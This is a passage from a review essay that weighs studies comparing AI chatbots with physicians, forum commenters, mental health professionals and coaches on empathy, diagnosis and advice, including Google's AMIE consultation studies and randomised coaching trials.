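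The judges were coauthors of the study, which could have influenced them even though they didn't know the source of each reply. Nobody had tested the rating scales beforehand, and the judges did not check the replies separately for errors. The physicians were volunteers writing about 50 words to a stranger, so they are a modest benchmark, as Collins argued.

### Two reviews of the evidence

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 such comparisons from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, the AI received significantly higher ratings for empathy. In the other two, both from dermatology, raters favoured the human replies.

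The reviewers could pool data from thirteen of the studies, all of which used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The combined effect size (d), which is the difference between the average AI and human scores divided by the spread of individual scores, was 0.87 in the AI's favour. If the ratings follow normal curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the effect size, 0.54 to 1.20, corresponds to 65% to 80% of the time.

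Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine of the 15 studies and serious in the other six. Seven studies used hand-picked questions and four relied on Reddit. In others, a human expert reviewed the AI's replies and blocked unsafe ones, so it is hard to say how the chatbot would have done alone. The raters were clinicians, psychology trainees or people standing in for patients, and these groups may not mean the same thing by empathy. Fourteen of the studies measured empathy with an unvalidated method, such as a single question the researchers made up. Howick, one of the reviewers, wrote in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (2025) that the raters used validated tools, but by the review's count only one study did.

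Richter and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* and reached a similar result. Language models got higher empathy ratings than physicians in five of six direct comparisons. Pooling the four studies with suitable data gave an effect size of 1.02, with a wide confidence interval of 0.44 to 1.60. About 73% of the variation between those four results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average doesn't describe any one setting well. The two reviews share Ayers and colleagues' study and probably others, so they are only partly independent. Richter and colleagues found no randomised trials.

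One of their ten studies used the Consultation and Relational Empathy measure, a validated ten-item questionnaire scored from 10 to 50. ChatGPT's answers to neurology questions scored only 1.38 points higher than the physicians' on this measure. This is a single result, but it suggests that a one-question scale may make the difference look larger than a detailed questionnaire would.

Newer models still get better ratings than doctors on forums. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with physicians' replies to health questions on Reddit. The physicians received more negative ratings on nine of ten criteria, all except the use of references. GPT-5 did worse than Gemini on empathy.

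In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT at answering real questions about medication, although ChatGPT's replies were more than twice as long. The blinding failed almost completely. Evaluators at three levels of experience each read 70 of ChatGPT's replies, and they recognised the reply as AI in all but one case.

### Advice from strangers

These medical studies compare assistants with practitioners rather than with the average person. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to that second comparison. They took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for help with self-discipline. For each post they compared four replies: the comment with the most votes, a comment at the 90th percentile of votes, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same prompt.

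The judges were 161 teachers, personal trainers, counsellors, human resources staff and others whose jobs involve advising people, all recruited online. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but concede that the word may not strictly apply. Each judge rated the replies to two posts without knowing their sources, then ranked the replies twice, first by overall effectiveness and then by how much they would help over several months.

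Each model beat both human comments in both rankings, by a wider margin in the second. The judges also found the models' replies more effective, clearer, more supportive and better tailored to the person. Some of the posts may have been in the models' training data, so Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o on 20 posts from November 2025. The result was the same, but this time three of the researchers did the rating.

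This was a harder test than one against the average person, because forum users had already picked out the top comment. If GPT-4o beats that comment, it very likely beats what a typical member of the forum would write. But the commenters were unpaid and writing in their spare time, and they couldn't ask the poster anything before the judges saw their advice, whereas a friend giving the same advice in person would at least hear why it hadn't worked before.

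The judges rated GPT-4o slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on almost everything, although they thought GPT-5 was a little less eager to please. Better scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks evidently don't guarantee better advice. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the goals of post-training affect the quality of advice, but they could not vary either model's training to test this.

### Feeling heard after harassment

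In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) collected replies to six abusive online comments, ranging from "You are an idiot" to "You deserve to die". The replies came from 604 laypeople, 216 mental health professionals with an average of nearly 15 years' experience, and four language models with no special training for emotional support. Because the study included both laypeople and professionals, it can also show whether expertise helped.

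In the second part, 431 people imagined receiving one of these comments from a stranger and asking for support. Each read one reply from GPT-4o, one from a professional and one from a layperson, in random order.

| Average rating, out of 7 | GPT-4o | Professionals | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.43 | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| Recognition of feelings | 5.25 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Feeling able to cope | 5.45 | 3.83 | 3.96 |

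The lead over the professionals in feeling heard has an effect size of 0.82, close to Howcroft and colleagues' pooled figure. The results were similar among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment.

The professionals had no advantage over laypeople, despite 15 years of clinical work. Bergner and colleagues point out that the replies were brief and that the writers knew nothing about the person or the background. They also suggest that professional norms favour understanding and problem-solving over open expressions of sympathy. The instructions may have contributed too, since the researchers asked the laypeople to imagine a friend in this situation and the professionals to write as if to a patient. One layperson told the imaginary friend that they were loved, which a psychologist could hardly write to a patient.

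The format also kept the professionals from using some of their skill. One of them wrote, "Let us process together how this comment has made you feel". In therapy, that sentence opens a conversation in which the therapist finds out what hurt and why, but no conversation could follow here, and the reply went straight on to advise blocking the harasser and reporting them to the site. The models' replies averaged 5.6 coping strategies, compared with 1.3 in the human replies, and the coping scale partly measured whether a reply helped people to make a plan.

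It is unclear whether those plans were good. About 65% of the models' suggestions involved confronting the problem, for example by answering or reporting the harasser. Three quarters of the laypeople's suggestions and 56% of the professionals' involved avoiding it, often by ignoring or blocking the person. In one example, GPT-4o responded to a severe comment by drafting a polite answer that ended by wishing the harasser kindness and understanding, and only then mentioned reporting and blocking. A therapist might reasonably put blocking first. Bergner and colleagues measured how able people felt to cope, but could not check whether they would cope better.

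The study also gives a reason to be careful with AI judges. In the first part, GPT-4o rated how well all the replies took the person's perspective, and gave the models an average of 5.86 and the professionals 2.64. In the second part, human readers rated a selection of these replies, and gave GPT-4o's 4.95 and the professionals' 4.23. Both GPT-4o and the human readers rated the AI replies higher, but the gap in the human ratings was less than a quarter as large.

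### Length, time and the written word

Length is the first explanation to check, because preference training tends to make assistants' replies longer and raters often prefer longer replies. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 questions from iCliniq, where people pay to ask physicians questions. The physicians' answers averaged 194 words, GPT-4o's 477 and Gemini's 889. The chatbots' answers were also harder to read. By a standard formula, the physicians' answers required about nine years of US schooling and Gemini's about eleven, while the American Medical Association recommends six or fewer for patient materials.

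Two coders classified the emotion in every sentence. Nearly all the replies were mostly neutral, whoever wrote them, but the chatbots expressed a wider range of emotions than the physicians did. Compassion was more prominent in Gemini's replies than in the physicians', but so was fear, which the coders defined to include warnings that something could be dangerous. Hope was less prominent in GPT-4o's replies than in the physicians'. Burns, Bice and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate the replies, so their study can't show whether length or emotion makes readers prefer a chatbot.

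Ayers and colleagues tried to test this by looking only at longer physician replies, and ChatGPT still won 62% of comparisons with the longest quarter. However, that quarter began at about 62 words, while ChatGPT's replies averaged 211, so even these physician replies were probably much shorter. Bergner and colleagues adjusted statistically for length and found that the lead remained. That is better evidence, but the adjustment depends on having enough long human replies and short AI replies to compare.

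In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues had a language model edit the top Reddit comments in two ways. One version fixed whatever gaps the model found, which raised the average length from 113 to 317 words. The other followed the human judges' suggestions and averaged 120 words. A new group of 49 judges ranked the long version first for overall effectiveness, followed by two edited versions of GPT-4o's advice, with the short version last. The short version still scored higher than the original comments had with the earlier judges, although Kumar and colleagues warn against comparing the two experiments too closely. Judges seem to like both additional material and better writing at about the same length.

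Length alone can't explain ChatGPT's wins, because it didn't win on medication. The cleanest test would limit the assistant to the length of the human replies. When Hackenburg and colleagues did this in a study of persuasion, the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared. None of the empathy studies described here limited the assistant's length in this way.

The effect of writing time is harder to separate from the effect of reply length. Howick notes that the AI had unlimited time to compose its replies, whereas doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and at least a third of general practitioners report burnout. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) found signs of haste in the physicians' replies that Ayers and colleagues had collected. Research assistants coded 13 features in the replies to 65 of the questions without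 knowing who had written them. On a three-point scale for seeming rushed, the physicians scored 2.42 and ChatGPT scored 1.11, the largest difference among the 13 features. ChatGPT also offered more reassurance, recognised feelings more often and used more collaborative language.

Some of the forum doctors did write like this. A 28-year-old with a possible narrowing of the aorta was terrified after reading that untreated patients live to 35 on average. The physician explained at length that this figure was for people who never get treatment, went through the complications the patient didn't seem to have, and insisted, "YOU are not a statistic". ChatGPT said that the outlook depends on many factors and advised trusting the healthcare team. The features that Ruben and colleagues coded explained 62% of the variation in empathy ratings across the physicians' replies. Readers evidently notice when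 a doctor makes the effort, which suggests that more time, or some training in writing to patients, would narrow the gap. Nobody has tested this by giving the doctors plenty of time and asking for their best reply.

Writing is also an unusual way for most clinicians to show that they care. Howick lists things a text can't do, such as holding a frightened child's hand, sitting in silence with a dying patient, or noticing from a teenager's posture that the real worry is something else. Comparing only written replies excludes these human skills but almost nothing a chatbot can do. Medical dialogues over several turns allow questions, though usually still in writing.

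### The same words under a different label

People who use ChatGPT know they are talking to a machine, but raters in blind studies aren't told who wrote a reply. Ruben and colleagues studied 1,454 online participants to measure the effect of being told. Each participant imagined being the patient and read one question and one reply. ChatGPT or a physician wrote each reply, and the researchers randomly varied whether they told the participant that its author was a chatbot or a physician.

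| Average empathy rating, out of 5 | Labelled as a physician's | Labelled as a chatbot's |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot label lowered the ratings of both kinds of reply by about 0.3 points, while ChatGPT's wording raised them by about a full point under either label. Trust ratings followed the same pattern. In ordinary use the labels are accurate, so the relevant comparison is 3.30 with 2.58, a smaller lead than a blind test would show but still a clear one.

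The researchers excluded about four in ten of the people they had recruited, including anyone who couldn't correctly say who had supposedly written the reply. The effect of the label is therefore clearest for attentive readers who took it in. Ruben and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did when people didn't know the source, but labeling the replies as AI reduced that effect.

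These experiments help interpret studies in which the blinding failed. Evaluators who recognise a chatbot may rate it lower for that reason, which could partly explain why ChatGPT did worse on medication. But Kumar and colleagues' judges flagged the models' advice as AI far more often than the human comments and still ranked it higher.

The label may also matter more in a real crisis than in a five-minute survey. Someone who has just quarrelled with their sister may care a good deal whether anybody read their message, while participants who only imagine being a patient have less reason to care.

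### From a caring reply to a better outcome

Blind ratings give good evidence that readers find assistants' written replies more empathetic than those of busy doctors and strangers online. The result holds for several models and kinds of judge, and in Ruben and colleagues' experiment it held even when readers were told truthfully whether a person or an AI wrote each reply. The evidence about skilled practitioners is much weaker, because hardly any of these studies chose people for their ability or gave them normal working conditions. Bergner and colleagues tested experienced professionals, but had them type replies to an imaginary patient.

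Blind ratings don't measure how much the replies help. Howick acknowledges that none of the 15 studies in his review measured harms, such as missed warning signs or bad advice. Kumar and colleagues asked their judges which advice would help most in the long run, but the judges could only guess, as labellers do.

Readers also differ in what they can check. Ruben and colleagues describe a study in which 17 rheumatology patients rated a chatbot's answers about as highly as a physician's, while four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's lower. The specialists may have seen problems that the patients couldn't, although four people is a very small sample.

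Some studies come closer to measuring a benefit. Richter and colleagues include one in which GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in simpler language, and patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10. Understanding a diagnosis is useful whether or not the text sounds kind. But the study compared the simplified reports with the originals, not with a doctor's explanation in person.

In one of Ayers and colleagues' cases, a man had found a hard lump on his penis and was worried about cancer. The physician told him it wasn't an emergency and he should take the first available appointment with his doctor, or go straight to a urologist if his insurance allowed it. ChatGPT discussed cysts, abscesses and lymph nodes, told him most such lumps are benign, and said he could reasonably wait until Monday if he had no symptoms and the lump hadn't changed. All three judges preferred ChatGPT's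 reply and gave its information the highest rating. The study can't show which reply would have got him to a urologist sooner.

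## Simulated consultations scored by experts

In a consultation, part of the doctor's job is to find out what the patient has left out, whereas someone who posts a health question on a forum has already decided what to mention. A woman who is always tired may not say that she stopped taking her thyroid tablets in the spring, because she doesn't see the connection. Her doctor has to ask about medicines, notice if she hesitates, and judge when to stop asking and recommend something. Mistakes also carry over from one turn to the next. If the doctor decides early on that she must be sleeping badly, he or she may ask only about sleep from then on, and a kind, well-written explanation at the end won't help her.

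Whole conversations are a harder test than single replies, especially for assistants whose training rewarded one reply at a time and may have discouraged them from asking questions. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that written exams don't reliably predict how well a doctor works with patients, and that AI systems do better on fixed questions than in conversation.

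Medical schools test these skills with the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE). *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes an exam in which candidates move through timed stations. At each one, a trained actor plays a patient from a scripted case, and the candidate takes a history, carries out an examination, interprets results or gives advice. Google has used this format in a series of studies of its own medical system.

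### AMIE against doctors over text chat

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025) compared AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system from Google, with 20 primary care physicians in Canada and India. The doctors had a median of seven years' experience after training. The 159 cases covered most of adult medicine but not psychiatry. For each case, an actor held two text chats of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order. Nobody told the actor which was which, and both AMIE and the doctors had instructions not to reveal whether they were human.

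Afterwards, AMIE and the doctor each submitted a plan and a ranked list of three to ten possible diagnoses. The actors filled in questionnaires based partly on those that British medical bodies use to assess doctors. Three specialists in the relevant field then scored both consultations without being told which was AMIE's. They had the full case file, including the correct diagnosis.

AMIE's first diagnosis was correct more often than the doctors', and AMIE remained more accurate when the specialists counted diagnoses further down each list. The doctors listed only about five diagnoses on average, so the comparisons that counted the most diagnoses favour AMIE. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 questions, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including those about empathy. The specialists' ratings showed no reliable difference between AMIE and the doctors in making things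 up, or in referring patients for in-person or video care when they should have.

To find out whether AMIE did better because it asked better questions or because it drew better conclusions from the answers, Tu and colleagues had it diagnose from transcripts of the doctors' consultations. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own consultations, and more accurate than the doctors'. The doctors had evidently obtained the information they needed, but AMIE was better at interpreting it. The researchers also cut the conversations short at various points and found that neither AMIE nor the doctors gathered useful information faster. An automatic grader scored these extra comparisons, but its results generally agreed with the specialists'.

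This result matters for interpersonal skill because obtaining information is the part of diagnosis that depends most on dealing with the patient. AMIE only matched ordinary practitioners on this measure, but it clearly outperformed them in medical reasoning and in how people rated its manner.

Text chat is more likely to have distorted the ratings of manner than any others. Doctors send patients messages about prescriptions and test results, but they usually take a history by talking. The doctors in the study had two practice sessions, while Google had designed AMIE for this format. AMIE also wrote longer and more structured replies, which Tu and colleagues think may have given readers the impression that it had spent more time on them. They say the study doesn't represent usual practice, even in telemedicine. The doctors were practitioners, but nobody had selected them for skill.

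### How the first AMIE learned its manner

To build this version of AMIE, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on exam questions, summaries of medical records and about 89,000 transcripts of real visits. The transcripts were full of interruptions and covered too few conditions, so the researchers also had AMIE practise with itself. They did not train it on human comparisons of replies, so its results don't measure the effect of RLHF.

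One copy of AMIE played a patient with a known condition, a second played the doctor, and a third decided when the conversation was over. A fourth copy had the correct diagnosis and criticised the doctor's performance. The doctor then started again with the same patient, using the feedback. After two rounds of this, the researchers added the dialogue to the training data if the doctor had reached the right diagnosis. Each cycle produced 11,686 dialogues about 5,230 conditions, and the newly trained model generated the dialogues for the next cycle.

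During a consultation, AMIE also summarised what it knew and what was missing before every reply, drafted a reply with further questions, and revised the draft to improve its accuracy and empathy and remove repetition.

Like the methods that use human raters, this training relies on selection, but an AI critic chooses which dialogues the model then imitates. It could therefore improve on the model's ordinary attempts without anyone judging pairs of replies. But the critic's feedback could only cover what the researchers had managed to put into its instructions. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that their simulated patients didn't cover the full range of personalities and motives. In simulated tests, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate for patients with poor English literacy.

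### Three visits instead of one

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer version of AMIE, built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 21 primary care physicians on 100 cases with three visits each. AMIE and the physicians again talked with patient actors by text chat. New symptoms, test results and responses to treatment arrived between visits. In half of the cases, the patient gave inconsistent information, had several conditions at once, or both. AMIE and the physicians could consult the same 627 clinical guidelines.

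Three specialists rated each plan. The table gives the share of cases in which their median rating was favourable, with AMIE's figure first.

| Specialists' judgement | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95% v 72% | 96% v 80% | 98% v 81% |
| Recommended the appropriate treatments | 87% v 66% | 90% v 62% | 94% v 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% v 62% | 95% v 65% | 95% v 67% |
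| Tests precise enough | 98% v 87% | 99% v 82% | 98% v 82% |

The specialists and actors also rated broader skills, such as sharing decisions and building a relationship. About half of these comparisons were ties. Across skills, visits and kinds of rater, AMIE won a median of 47% of comparisons and the doctors 7%. Over the three visits, the specialists increasingly preferred AMIE at building a relationship.

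The largest gap was in precision, and it partly reflects what each side had been told to write. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* contains AMIE's instructions, which were to name the test, the sample and the purpose, and to give the dose of any drug. They included an example of a vague order to avoid. AMIE then combined four drafts into a final plan, which took about 80 seconds. This precision is useful because patients need to know which antibiotic to take and for how long, but a doctor who writes "antibiotics" at the end of a chat may also know the dose.

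The scoring also rewarded following the guidelines that the researchers had designed the cases around. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), notes that guidelines often don't fit an individual practice and that experienced clinicians depart from them more often than novices do. A skilled doctor could therefore lose points for departing from a guideline with good reason.

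The specialists seem to have agreed with each other unusually well. They were asked whether AMIE had done at least as well as the doctor, and on empathy their agreement was 0.95 on Randolph's kappa. For a yes-or-no question, this kappa is twice the rate of agreement minus one, so they agreed about 97.5% of the time. Because a tie counted as a yes, the figure shows that specialists agreed AMIE was no worse, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they agreed it was better.

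### What preference training added to AMIE

Unlike the first version, this AMIE went through reinforcement learning with a reward model. The reward model learned from about 4,500 pairs of answers, a little under half of them in datasets that the researchers attributed to human experts. Most of those pairs consisted of an expert's recommendation for a breast cancer or heart case and AMIE's. Nobody had compared the two, and the researchers labelled the expert's as better by default. Clinical experts directly compared replies to patients in only 470 pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged another 2,184 such pairs.

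Much of AMIE's warmth came more directly from its training examples and its prompt. Before fine-tuning, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite transcripts of real visits so that the doctor's messages were longer and "very empathetic". In one original, a patient mentions bladder surgery a year earlier, and the doctor asks who did it and whether it helped at all. In the rewritten version, the doctor says he or she is sorry to hear about the problem and that it must be frustrating, and asks two numbered questions. The researchers also instructed AMIE to appear warm, empathetic and professional during the study. A model can pick up this manner without any rater expressing a preference for it.

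Liévin and colleagues ran a simulated version of their study to see what the extra training had contributed. One language model played the patients and another scored the results. The figures below compare versions of the complete system that differ only in the underlying model.

| Share of 300 simulated visits rated favourably | Gemini 1.5 Flash, unmodified | The same model with AMIE's training | Gemini 2.5 Flash, unmodified |
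|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about family history | 84.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Checks that the patient has understood | 77.3% | 80.7% | 96.0% |
| Involves the patient in decisions | 96.3% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Escalates care appropriately | 94.0% | 89.7% | 98.3% |
| Plan appropriate | 79.0% | 72.3% | 93.7% |

The training made AMIE somewhat better at taking a history and probably worse at planning treatment, though differences of three or four points could easily be chance. Liévin and colleagues chose the trained model anyway because they considered good conversation crucial for a study with actors. A newer general model without the medical training did better on every measure, much as a strong general model outscored the specially trained ones on emotional support.

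The comparison doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning, so the effect of the preferences alone is unknown. It also can't show whether the training made AMIE kinder. The automatic grader rated nearly every version's empathy favourably, so the researchers dropped that question.

### When the doctors could speak

Nagda and colleagues removed much of the doctors' disadvantage by moving the consultation to a video call. They compared a new version of AMIE with ten US primary care physicians on 100 cases played by 15 professional actors. This version prompts two general Gemini models to fill three roles. A "talker" speaks with the patient and replies within about three seconds. A "planner" keeps a list of possible diagnoses and of things still to ask or do. A third component monitors the video and audio for signs such as a wince or a cough and stores them.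 The talker uses the latest notes from the other two without waiting for them to finish.

Twenty other primary care physicians scored the recordings, partly with a 20-point checklist written for each case.

| Share of available points | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist | 83% | 68% |
| Taking a history | 86% | 78% |
| Observing and examining | 74% | 47% |
| Clinical reasoning | 90% | 76% |
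| Planning treatment | 79% | 67% |
| Communication | 85% | 68% |

AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases and the doctors' in 77%. Consultations with AMIE and with the doctors both took about nine minutes, so extra time doesn't explain AMIE's higher accuracy.

The actors were less impressed by AMIE's manner. They preferred it to the doctors for assessing and explaining their condition, but their ratings showed no reliable difference in empathy or in addressing their concerns. They rated the doctors higher on rapport and partnership, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either. In interviews, some actors described AMIE as thorough and unhurried but found the doctors' conversation more natural.

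In the first text study, by contrast, the actors had rated AMIE higher on almost everything. The two studies used different systems, doctors and actors, so the change can't be attributed to speech alone. It fits Nagda and colleagues' view that text studies may underestimate doctors. The empathy results from written replies also seem less general, since a typed "that sounds miserable" lacks a doctor's tone of voice. The professional evaluators still rated AMIE higher for empathy, 82% to 71%, so those watching the consultation seem to have valued different things from those taking part.

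Two features of the design could have skewed the actors' ratings, one against the doctors and the other against AMIE. The doctors had to turn their cameras off because AMIE has no face, so they couldn't use eye contact or facial expressions. AMIE's voice was audibly synthetic, so the actors could tell when they were talking to a machine. Ruben and colleagues found that people rate a reply as less empathetic when it is labelled as a chatbot's, and recognising the machine may have lowered AMIE's ratings in the same way.

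AMIE also failed to detect that one actor moved the left knee when asked for the right. In a separate set of 500 short automated tests, it scored 29% on reading mood and emotional expression and 3% on nystagmus, which is rapid involuntary eye movement. Sometimes it detected a problem but didn't act on it. A counsellor who couldn't tell that a client's cheerful voice didn't match their words would have a serious weakness, even if the counsellor's replies were excellently worded.

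### Checklists, automatic graders and training to the test

A checklist makes expert scoring more consistent, but it also fixes in advance what counts as a good consultation, so a doctor can lose points for skipping an examination that wouldn't have helped. In the video study, the scores of AMIE and the doctors differed most on observing and examining. AMIE methodically led the actors through movements and self-examinations, while the doctors relied more on questions, perhaps because they normally examine patients in person. Nagda and colleagues say it isn't clear how often these examinations are necessary or worth the patient's effort. Video also made little difference to AMIE's diagnoses compared with text, which suggests that the history alone was usually enough.

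OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies doctors' criteria to chat assistants on a larger scale, but it scores only the response to an existing dialogue. Responding is easier than conducting the whole dialogue, because someone else has already chosen the earlier questions. If the transcript mentions the patient's thyroid tablets, for example, the assistant only has to recognise that they matter, without having to ask about them.

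Large tests of this kind usually need a language model as the grader, and Google's own results show why that is risky. While designing the multi-visit system, Liévin and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro choose between machine-written treatment plans and reference plans written by experts. It chose the machine's plans 75% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the method. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes this as a known bias of automatic graders towards machine-written text, and adds that they also favour longer text. The researchers used the grader only to compare versions of their own system, where the bias matters less because it applies to every version. In a comparison with doctors, the same bias would put the doctors at a disadvantage.

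Human doctors scored the consultations in the main AMIE studies, so this bias can't explain those results. But it would affect a future system if developers used such a grader as the reward. Nagda and colleagues suggest using their simulated encounters and scoring criteria to train the next system, and cite work in which reinforcement learning with simulated patients improved accuracy and safety. Such training could well make the system better at consultations, but the criteria would then be a poor test of it, just as a reward model's score stops being informative once a model has been optimised for it. A fair test would need new cases, with criteria from experts who had no part in the training.

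### What a patient actor leaves out

Actors give every candidate the same case, which makes the comparison fair, but they can play only conditions that someone can act. The video study therefore included no rashes, and few actors were old enough to be typical patients for severe heart or lung disease. Most cases in the first AMIE study involved a real illness, whereas much of the work in primary care is establishing that nothing serious is wrong. Only ten of the study's 159 cases were designed mainly to test that. AMIE seemed to do well on those too, but ten are too few to be sure.

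Nagda and colleagues add that real patients bring unscripted behaviour and emotion. A frightened patient may change the subject whenever the doctor mentions a biopsy, or say "fine" and mean the opposite. An actor can play this, but the scriptwriter has to know in advance which difficulties to include. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) also concluded that relying on simulations limits what the multi-visit results can show. Google has since tested AMIE with real patients in a clinic, though on a much smaller range of questions.

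These limits matter even more for counselling. A medical case comes with a correct diagnosis and a set of acceptable plans, so specialists can tell whether a pleasant conversation reached the right conclusions. A session about the quarrel with the sister has no such answer key. An expert could check whether the assistant asked what happened before offering advice, or whether it responded safely to a mention of self-harm. But advice in the fifth minute might come too early for one client and be a relief to another. The AMIE studies are little help here. The first excluded psychiatry, and the second used depression only in its practice cases. The third included some psychiatric cases but scored them as medical consultations. An assistant's skill at finding the cause of chest pain is weak evidence that it can listen to someone's grief without trying to fix it.

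An actor also has no reason to ignore good advice. In the three-visit study, the scenarios specified the patient's later symptoms and responses to treatment, so the second visit would present the same patient whether the doctor had persuaded a reluctant patient to take the tablets or had only prescribed them.

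## Trials of coaching and personal advice

People who see a coach have to act on the conversation afterwards, but they may not do so. In randomised trials, researchers assign people to a coach or a chatbot and ask them weeks later how much progress they have made towards their goals. This is closer to what clients want than a rating of the conversation, although most trials still rely on self-reported progress.

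### Accredited coaches against a chatbot

*A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching* (de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Nearly all of the 114 participants were managers at an international education company. Each chose two goals. One group had four weekly one-hour video sessions with an accredited coach, a second was asked to spend an hour a week with a chatbot on WhatsApp, and the third went on a waiting list and got a human coach a month later.

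The coaches averaged 14.5 years of practice, had full sessions and could choose their own methods, so they came much closer to skilled practitioners at work than the forum doctors in the blind-rating studies did.

| After one month | Waiting list | Human coach | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated success on first goal, from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Self-rated success on second goal | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
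| Perceived stress | 25.1 | 22.4 | 25.1 |
| Working alliance | 34.9 | 66.9 | 40.1 |

Human coaching raised success on the first goal compared with the waiting list, with an effect size (d) of 0.63. The chatbot's effect was 0.20, which could easily be chance. On the second goal, the effects were 0.75 for human coaching and 0.22 for the chatbot. When the people on the waiting list were given human coaches, their success on the first goal rose too, while the chatbot group still hadn't improved significantly.

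Working alliance is the bond between coach and client and their agreement on goals and tasks. The chatbot group scored only slightly higher on it than the waiting-list group, whose members had no coach to rate.

De Haan and colleagues compared each kind of coaching with the waiting list, but didn't compare the two kinds with each other. A significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other don't establish that the two differ. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the coaches' lead over the chatbot at about 0.4 for the first goal and 0.5 for the second, with a margin of error of nearly 0.5 either way. The coaches probably did better, but the trial was too small to show by how much.

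The chatbot also differed greatly from a current assistant. It followed a fixed script for setting goals and reflecting on them, and a language model filled in questions and summaries to suit the conversation. The result therefore provides little evidence about RLHF, even if the language model was trained with it.

The managers didn't use the chatbot much either. They averaged 4.8 sessions of about 18 minutes, roughly an hour and a half in total, instead of the planned four hours. Twelve of the 37 never started using it, and four of those asked for a human coach instead. Only one person in the group assigned human coaches skipped the coaching.

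When people who hadn't taken up their coaching were excluded, the chatbot's effect on the first goal rose to 0.42, which was still not significant, and the coaches' effect rose to 0.70. On the second goal, the gap remained wide, with effects of 0.25 for the chatbot and 0.83 for the coaches. This comparison is less reliable because people who persist with a chatbot may be more committed to their goals to begin with, and 25 users are too few to detect a moderate effect. Among those assigned to the chatbot, spending more time with it was not associated with greater success, which is weak evidence against the idea that they needed more of it.

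Low use of the chatbot is arguably part of the result, because a scheduled video call with a coach gives a busy manager a reason to turn up, and a chatbot that is available at any hour doesn't. The figures that include non-users are therefore the relevant ones for an employer deciding what to offer its staff. They are less suited to judging whether a chatbot can coach as well as a person, because they reflect both how well it coaches and whether people used it.

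Other features of the trial could have exaggerated the difference. The researchers didn't preregister their analysis. The managers knew which kind of coaching they had, and because they had volunteered for coaching by experienced professionals, some may have been disappointed to get a chatbot. They also rated their own success, and their ratings correlated only weakly with their line managers' ratings (0.18 and 0.29 for the two goals). Someone who enjoyed four good conversations may feel they have made more progress than their line manager can see. Terblanche's commercial interest in the chatbot, however, could have biased the results in the chatbot's favor.

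### A scripted coach that kept up

De Haan and Terblanche had earlier worked on a comparison with a very different result. *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) combined two trials with students at a UK business school. In the first, which began in 2017, students had either six monthly one-hour sessions with a qualified coach or no coaching. In the second, which began in 2019, students either used a chatbot called Vici or had no coaching. Vici followed a script and did not use a language model. It asked users why a goal mattered and whether it was feasible, got them to commit to actions, and later checked whether they had carried them out.

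The students' score was their self-rated success on each goal multiplied by the goal's difficulty, averaged over two goals.

| Goal attainment score | Start | After six months | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coach | 27.7 | 41.3 | 41.2 |
| Control group of that trial | 26.0 | 33.5 | 37.7 |
| Vici | 26.1 | 39.4 | 41.1 |
| Control group of that trial | 27.2 | 34.6 | 35.0 |

After six months, students with a human coach had gained 6.1 points more than their control group, and students with Vici 5.9 more than theirs. By the last survey, the Vici group's lead over its control group had grown to 7.3 points, while the human-coached group's lead had shrunk to 1.7, mostly because its control group had caught up. Students with human coaches had no more sessions after the sixth month, but those with Vici could keep using it.

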